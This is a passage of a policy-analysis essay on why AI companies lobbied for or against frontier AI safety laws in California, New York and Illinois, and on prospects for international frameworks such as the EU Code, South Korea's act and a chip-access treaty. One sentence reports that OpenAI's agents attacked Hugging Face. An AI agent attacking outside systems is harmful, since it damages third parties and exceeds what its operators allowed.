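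The people who would gain most from safety rules can't organize to support them. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups, points out that future victims of gun violence don't yet know who they are. The same is true of future victims of an AI catastrophe, and anyone a safety law saves will probably never find out.

Olson also argued that a single industry often wins a tariff or a tax loophole because nobody else has organized around the question. Companies do much worse on issues that divide the whole country, where they face unions and other large groups. AI companies are therefore likely to have the most influence while safety rules are an obscure technical subject, and to lose some of it once the public pays attention.

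### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by whether its costs and its benefits fall on a few people or on many. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book, sets out the four combinations. The examples here are new.

| | A few gain | Almost everyone gains |
|---|---|---|
| A few pay | Interest-group politics: record companies against AI developers over copyright | Entrepreneurial politics: safety duties for frontier developers |
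| Almost everyone pays | Client politics: a tax loophole for one industry | Majoritarian politics: a state pension funded by a general tax |

Entrepreneurial politics is named for the person who takes up the cause of people who have not organized, as Scott Wiener did in California. That person must overcome organized opponents, so Wilson's table predicts that frontier safety bills will be hard but not impossible to pass.

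Supporters of the bills soon organized too, through groups such as Encode and later Public First Action. CSIS notes that many groups worked on both the American bills and the European Code of Practice, and that some shared philanthropic funders. Olson would have expected a few large donors, rather than millions of small ones, to pay for such a cause.

The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws looks like client politics, since it would have helped a few companies at the public's expense. On that model it should have passed quietly, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Opposition from state officials explains much of this result. They stood to lose their own powers, which is a concentrated cost, and attorneys general and governors already had organizations through which to object.

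DeLong also relays the scholar Peter Schuck's question about what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. Frontier AI is such a case, because companies can't be sure which of them a rule will hurt in three years, and experts disagree about whether the catastrophe is likely. People must therefore act on their beliefs about the costs and benefits, which leaves more room for argument and changes of mind than a simple count of winners and losers suggests.

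### Rules that companies want

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Companies can use the state to get subsidies, weaken substitutes for their products, fix prices and, above all, keep out new rivals. For example, the federal board that regulated American airlines had admitted no new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Stigler also found that in the early 1930s, states set lower weight limits for trucks where trucks competed most directly with railways. He treated rules that really hurt an industry as exceptions.

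David Sacks was arguing in this tradition when he dismissed Amodei's plan for limits as "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. According to an essay on ProMarket, Stigler overclaimed with his "as a rule". Wilson also thought capture too simple, and wrote that a single theory of regulatory politics was about "as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease".

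If Stigler's theory holds for AI, the largest developers should ask for regulation, preferably a licence that newcomers would struggle to get. OpenAI did call for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. But OpenAI, Google and Meta then opposed SB 1047, and none of the three state laws makes a developer prove that it is safe or competent before it can operate, though New York and Illinois do require registration.

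### What companies spent, and what the rules cost

Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That figure excludes companies' in-house lobbyists and includes payments that also covered other subjects. Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) reports that the firms earned more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

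Individual companies spend less than these totals might suggest. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million on federal lobbying across all subjects, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Meta also spent the most of the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year before (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*).

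The technology industry spent $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Big Tech spends big in California*. Meta accounted for nearly $30 million of that, including $20 million for a political committee that supports candidates who favour light AI rules. In 2024, Google spent $10 million in California to defeat AI rules and a bill to fund journalism, Route Fifty (2026) reports. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in that much roughly every 13 minutes in 2025, when its revenue was about $403 billion. On top of lobbying, a small group of AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

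The organizations spending this money had different aims. Anthropic lobbied for several of the safety bills, and the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. So Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

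Companies have to disclose what they spend on federal lobbying but not on compliance, and reliable estimates of compliance costs are scarce. Anthropic's view that SB 53 mostly formalized existing practice suggests that complying costs the leading developers little. The $12 million in the example above would pay for 20 staff at $500,000 each and a $2 million audit. That is 0.024% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, and 2.4% for one that takes in $500 million.

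### Why fight a cheap rule

A company may care less about the cost of complying with a bill than about what could follow from it. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in revenue makes these estimates:

| Consequence of the law | Estimate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Certain | $12 million |
| A stricter later law costing $1 billion | 5 percentage points more likely | $50 million |
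| A delayed release costing $400 million | 5% chance | $20 million |
| A damages award of $10 billion | 0.1% chance | $10 million |

The law now has an expected cost of $92 million. A $5 million lobbying campaign that makes the bill ten percentage points less likely to pass is worth $9.2 million to the company. If compliance were the only cost, the same campaign would be worth $1.2 million, so the company probably wouldn't run it.

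The fear that modest rules would lead to stricter ones was justified, since New York and Illinois each added to California's terms. But an early law can also help companies. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect": after California settled on a milder final text for SB 53, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. A company that expects some law to pass therefore has a reason to support a weak one early.

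Delay matters a great deal to companies in a race. OpenAI spent more in the second quarter of 2026 than in any previous quarter, and Axios notes that the government had held up the release of OpenAI's latest model. The timing doesn't prove a connection, since almost every AI company was spending more.

Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* argues that companies fought SB 1047 to avoid liability for harm, and used other arguments because they could not admit this. This motive is hard to test for, but OpenAI's support in 2026 for an Illinois bill with a liability shield is consistent with it. OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53, which created no new liability for catastrophes, so liability can't be the whole explanation.

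New York's legislators also removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, although CSIS calls such protections highly effective and inexpensive. Protecting an employee who reports a danger requires almost no staff or equipment, but it makes embarrassing disclosures more likely.

### Whether the early bills were modest

Opponents of SB 1047 disputed that it was modest. CSIS partly agrees, reporting that the bill went much further than the EU's AI Act in regulating general-purpose models. It also reports that unnamed experts thought even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. European legislators never considered two of its requirements, a mandatory shutdown mechanism and duties for companies that rent out computing power.

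Supporters called the California bill "light touch" because it left developers to design their own precautions, according to Communications of the ACM's *California’s AI Act Vetoed*. The European law is stricter in some ways, such as its lower compute threshold and turnover-based fines.

Both descriptions of SB 1047 are defensible. A careful developer would have paid little to comply, but the duty of reasonable care, and a release ban like the one in the first RAISE Act, would have let a court overrule the developer's judgement. SB 53 had neither provision and was modest on any reading, so it is a better test of how companies respond to modest rules. OpenAI and the main trade associations still opposed it or demanded changes.

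### Five explanations

Lobbying explains the content of these laws better than whether they passed. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in the year of Google's $10 million campaign, and SB 53 passed easily while OpenAI lobbied against it. The companies and their trade associations had more success when only a few people made the decision. California's legislators dropped the audits from SB 53 in late amendments, after opponents complained. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills such as the RAISE Act while it awaited Hochul's decision. She signed it only after legislators agreed to a weaker text. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, said that the bill had "created its own weather system". A governor can veto a bill that both chambers have passed, so a company needs to persuade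 only one person. The clearest counterexample is Illinois, where trade associations asked Pritzker for a veto and he signed the audits into law.

Poor drafting hurt Colorado's AI law, which the state's governor and attorney general had doubts about from the start. It also explains why Anthropic became more supportive of California's SB 1047 after the August 2024 amendments. But Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the improved bill, and it lost votes in the state Senate. If drafting had been the opponents' main objection, the amendments should have won over more of them.

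Many opponents sincerely doubted the risk. Lofgren wanted rules based on demonstrated harms, such as deepfakes, and the Communications of the ACM column found no scientific consensus about dangers to public safety and called AI systems that people could not stop implausible. Opposition weakened somewhat as evidence of danger accumulated, as would be expected if these doubts mattered. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, a senior White House adviser, talked of an order requiring powerful models to be "proven safe" before release, though the order the president signed in June was voluntary. OpenAI asked California for stricter rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But doubt poorly explains the companies' own opposition, because several of them had publicly promised to guard against the same catastrophes. Most of the leading developers did not support SB 1047,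 although thirty-seven of their employees did.

The dispute over which government should regulate AI explains the trouble in Congress much better than it explains the industry's opposition. OpenAI argued in 2024 that Congress, not California, should regulate risks to national security, but it later supported the Illinois law. Industry groups also opposed the federal draft of June 2026, the Washington Examiner reported, although a company that objects only to state regulation should welcome an equivalent federal law. American companies lobbied against the EU's rules too, even though those rules apply across 27 countries and so spare them a patchwork. In contrast, state officials helped defeat the moratorium in Congress, and state legislators attacked the June draft because of the authority it would have taken from them.

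Fear of losing to rivals should make companies oppose a law that binds only them and support one that binds everyone, as in the two-company game. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this prediction. Mistral and Aleph Alpha's opposition in Europe also fits, because they would have had less money than their American rivals to spend on compliance. OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 does not fit, because the law covered its main American competitors equally. A company might still oppose a law that treats competitors equally if it thought it was winning the race, or if it worried about competitors in China that would ignore it.

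No explanation accounts for every case, but lobbying and the dispute over who should regulate together explain the most. Lobbying weakened the state laws, mainly through governors and late amendments, and the dispute blocked a federal one. Honest doubt about the danger made both easier, because legislators who were unsure had less reason to resist.

### Why three states succeeded

California, New York and Illinois nevertheless passed frontier AI laws within ten months, counting New York's from Governor Hochul's signature in December 2025. The usual explanation is that these laws copied what companies already did, and CSIS's comparison of the bills fits this.

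The explanation has two weaknesses. SB 1047 passed the legislature and failed because one person, the governor, vetoed it. And Illinois's audit requirement goes beyond what most developers did voluntarily, yet the state House passed it with no votes against. CSIS suggests that the laws may resemble company practice because the same people helped shape both. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave their views on all the main proposals, and Rishi Bommasani helped write both the California report and part of the European Code. Legislators may also have become more confident once another state had gone first.

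Critics suspect large companies of supporting these laws to burden smaller rivals. Regulation has often had that effect. The economist Sam Peltzman cites drug approval, which established firms can afford more easily than small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010, after which many small banks closed (Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022)).

Supporters reply that the $500 million revenue threshold exempts those rivals from the main duties. This is a good answer for start-ups but a weaker one for a company that has just crossed the threshold, which would pay 2.4% of its revenue in the example above while its largest competitor paid a hundredth of that share. The criticism is stronger for the European rules on general-purpose models, which have no such revenue threshold.

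Stigler's own article also predicts something like the $500 million threshold. He noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government shared out oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily needs, while the largest got 3.8%. Start-ups have similar appeal to legislators. The opposition of Google, Meta and OpenAI to SB 1047 is further evidence against the simple version of the charge, since they would hardly have opposed the bill if they had expected it to protect them from competition.

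### What the public wanted

Most polls found support for AI safety rules, but the answers depended heavily on the question. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, reported that 65% of Californians supported SB 1047. More than 80% agreed that developers of advanced AI should have to build in safety measures and should be accountable for catastrophic harm, a statement that is easy to agree with because it mentions no costs.

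The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, commissioned its own poll in 2024. The question described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups that disobeyed orders from "state bureaucrats", and the possibility that companies might leave California. After reading this, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The description was misleading, since the bill's cost thresholds would have exempted small start-ups. The gap between the two polls suggests that many people had no settled opinion about the bill itself.

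National surveys often measure broader attitudes toward AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. But a person can worry about AI because of jobs or schoolwork and have no view on safety frameworks.

Even firm public support may not change the law. About 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favour stronger background checks for gun show purchases, according to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, but Congress has repeatedly rejected them because the opponents are better organized. Politicians do respond to an unorganized public if they expect voters to get angry and know whom to blame.

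Members of Congress can also show concern about AI without passing anything. They had introduced at least 99 AI bills by October 2026, about half of them meant to reduce harms, according to a count that POGO cites. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Bloomberg Government that in a midterm year legislators become less willing to pass a large bill that the other party could claim as a victory.

Voters who wanted strict rules could blame Newsom for vetoing SB 1047. They had a much harder time blaming anyone for the lack of audits in SB 53, because legislators removed the audit requirement in amendments that few people outside Sacramento followed, and then voted for the bill.

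## Whether one framework could hold across countries

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell the same models in many countries, and Chinese companies release models anyone can download. No single government can regulate all of these developers. A common framework would have to include Chinese developers, or at least be effective without their participation.

### Similar duties, different scope

The American state laws, the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments all centre on published safety frameworks and risk assessments. CSIS doubts that this similarity is a "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide in order to sell in Europe. The first influential text was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order, but the state laws still use its threshold. CSIS thinks the rules are also alike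 because their advisers overlapped, though people from poorer countries were largely missing.

Governments agree much less about which models and harms to cover, and who should enforce the rules.

| | Main target | Harms covered | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Models above 10^26 operations | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | State attorneys general |
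| EU | Models above 10^25 operations, and others the AI Office selects | Similar dangers, plus large-scale manipulation and violations of rights | AI Office |
| South Korea | Generative AI, "high-impact" uses, and models of at least 10^26 operations | Harm to life, safety and basic rights | Science ministry |
| China | Generative AI services offered to the public | Banned content, discrimination, breaches of privacy | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
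| Britain | No frontier AI law | None set for frontier models | Nobody |

If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations contributes to a person's death, a developer that has signed the EU Code has ten days to report it. California's law does not cover the model. A company can write one safety framework for both places, but it needs separate lists of the models and incidents that each set of rules covers.

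### The argument about China

The Trump administration has argued most consistently that domestic rules would hand the lead to China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and Treasury Secretary Bessent has used the same argument against a pause. This argument holds only if China is close behind and less restrained, and the rules would slow American companies enough for China to overtake them.

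China is close behind the United States. At the end of 2026, its best models trailed the strongest American models on the market by some months, though the American companies also had better models they had not released.

But Chinese developers have rules of their own. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to use lawful training data and keep out banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies should test a model with at least 2,000 questions, and the model should refuse at least 95% of those it ought to refuse. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-made content.

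China also mixes law and standards. In practice, its companies need official clearance before a public launch, which no American state requires. However, China's 2023 rules are mostly about political control and public order. They do not require companies to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, and they exempt models that a company has not offered to the public.

There is little evidence on whether publishing a framework or reporting incidents slows a company down. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, but Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain its 7%. The AI Act might explain the extra four percentage points in the EU, although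 privacy and competition law could account for some of them. The figures also measure only when customers received a model, and a company can delay a release in the EU while it keeps training its next model.

Suppose an American developer has a six-month lead over a Chinese rival. Writing a framework and reporting incidents take up the time of lawyers and safety staff, but training continues. If a law instead made the developer wait three months for approval before each training run, and the rival did not have to wait, the lead would be gone after two runs.

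The argument about China is therefore weak against California's SB 53 and much stronger against a licence for each training run, or the pause that Sanders and Casar want. SB 1047 falls between them, because most of its duties were paperwork but its limits on dangerous models applied even inside the company. Some safety rules may help preserve a lead, because a rival that stole a model's weights could catch up quickly. Every framework CSIS compared, except Anthropic's proposal, includes security measures.

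Domestic rules also cannot remove dangers from abroad. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from an inquiry by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that Chinese open-weight models are easy to adopt and hard to control once released. A criminal in Ohio could download one regardless of what California requires of OpenAI. This is a good reason to want international rules, but it hardly justifies leaving the strongest models, which are American, unregulated.

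### Britain's voluntary tests

Britain tests frontier models without a legal right to access them. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026), says that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, who were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models in October 2026. Ministers had spent the previous weeks working with the companies and the American government to keep this access.

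The British government has sent mixed signals about legislation. Narayan promised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that "We will legislate wherever necessary". A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith says the amendment would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world if, for example, a British energy company relied on their models. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower aim of learning how AI security incidents happen, with regulations to follow.

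In November the Commons committee identified ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of mandatory incident reports and of any power to stop a release. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a new frontier AI law and compulsory tests before release. He said that Britain might lose access to the best models and that no single country could pass such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). He added that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to models if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, answered that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

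Reynolds's claim about single countries is too broad, since South Korea has passed a law. He is more convincing about compulsory tests in a market of Britain's size. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain has neither America's influence over the industry nor the EU's market power. But Britain can also lose access to AI models without passing any law. According to CSIS, the American export-control directive of June 2026 shut foreigners out of Mythos and Fable.

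### South Korea's statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies must label AI-generated content and manage the risks of high-impact uses, such as medical devices and hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must also assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

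Some businesses objected even to this. Six months after the act took effect, companies were still questioning the criteria for high-impact AI, according to the Korean news site Edaily. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation asked the government to extend the penalty-free period beyond January 2027 because the detailed criteria were still unsettled, and start-ups said they were not ready either, ETNews reported. Late standards caused the same problem in Europe, where the fines are far larger, so uncertainty about what a law requires seems to bother companies even when the fines are small.

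Korea's government added national ethics principles in August, but these have no legal force. Experts considered them closer to a declaration of values than to rules (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). Korea has shown that a medium-sized country can pass a law covering frontier models, but nobody will know how developers respond to enforcement there until the government starts fining companies.

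### Rules set by a large market

A common framework could emerge if a large market set rules that companies then followed everywhere. The market has to be too valuable to leave, its regulator able to enforce the rules, and separate versions for each region impractical for companies to run. Frontier AI only partly meets the last condition. A developer trains a model once for the whole world, so a rule about training affects every country. But the developer can release the model in some countries and hold it back in others.

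Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, with 20% from the EU and 3% from Britain. Leaving the EU would cost it $10 billion a year, and leaving Britain $1.5 billion. The developer would obey a rule that cost it $100 million a year to stay in either market. If a rule delayed every new model and cost $3 billion a year worldwide, the developer would obey it to stay in the EU but would rather leave Britain. This example supports Reynolds's worry about strict rules, but not about modest ones.

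Large markets influence foreign companies. When the EU's powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, Korean businesses expected little extra effect at home but thought companies selling abroad had to prepare, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026). But a Chinese developer with no European customers has nothing to lose by ignoring the EU, and its open-weight models may reach Europe anyway.

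### Accepting each other's audits

Countries with similar laws could also recognise each other's checks, so that an AI developer could hire one auditor instead of one for every country. The EU and the United States already accept each other's inspections of many medicine factories. In *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, 심 (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wants AI rules built on international standards because differing national rules discourage investment. AWS sells in many of these markets, so common standards would save it money.

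Mutual recognition works only if the audits check the same thing. Outside evaluators under the EU Code test directly how dangerous a model is, and the AI Office could learn little about that from a clean compliance report from Illinois. Governments would also need a shared way to exclude careless auditors. Otherwise, developers could hire those auditors in the most lenient country and use their reports everywhere.

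### A treaty backed by access to chips

Neither of these routes reaches a country that refuses to take part. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving only participating countries access to advanced chips. The plan is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without safeguards.

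Under the plan, each member country would first regulate its own developers. Developers would have to notify the government before a frontier training run, assess the risks and protect the model from theft, and might later need approval to start a run. An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and check that countries and companies followed them. It would begin by comparing published documents and might eventually inspect data centres. Members would sign a Secure Chips Agreement, promising to export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant.

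Suppose a Gulf state wants 100,000 advanced chips but has no frontier AI law. It would have to pass one and satisfy the agency before it could import them. If it later allowed a secret training run, deliveries would stop, and within a few years its existing chips would be out of date.

The agency could check remotely that chips had not moved. It would send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a reply that arrives within two thousandths of a second proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away.

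Few governments would need to agree at first, because many steps in making these chips depend on a single company. According to Belfield, those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. National testing bodies could provide the agency's first experts. Ten countries, including Britain, the United States and South Korea, formed a network of such bodies with the EU. An alternative plan would certify whole countries, as international aviation bodies do, instead of inspecting companies and data centres. It would be less intrusive but would rely more on each government's honesty.

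Belfield acknowledges several weaknesses. Countries could smuggle chips or make their own. Better training methods would also weaken the controls, because countries would need fewer chips. States denied access to such a powerful technology might resent the arrangement as unfair.

Inspections would be hard to negotiate as well. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, and AI companies have similar secrets to protect. The International Atomic Energy Agency took about 13 years from its founding to agree on model rules for inspections, so an AI agency founded in 2027 and moving at the same pace would have them in about 2040.

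The most serious weakness is that China would probably stay out. Belfield expects the agency to be made up of American allies, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese anger over existing chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The plan would then fail to bind the rival that opponents of domestic rules worry about most, and would give China another reason to make its own chips. Belfield replies that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the controls in force in 2024 did not. But in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Such sales would give China less reason to accept safety rules in order to get chips.

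Belfield also expected the international AI summits to develop the common safeguards. According to CSIS, the summits have since turned towards investment, adoption and national sovereignty. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the Commons committee is collecting evidence on how to use it to secure a global convention on AI safety. The G20 includes the United States and China, which both signed a declaration on AI risks at the first summit, held in Britain in 2023, but the declaration imposed no duties on developers.
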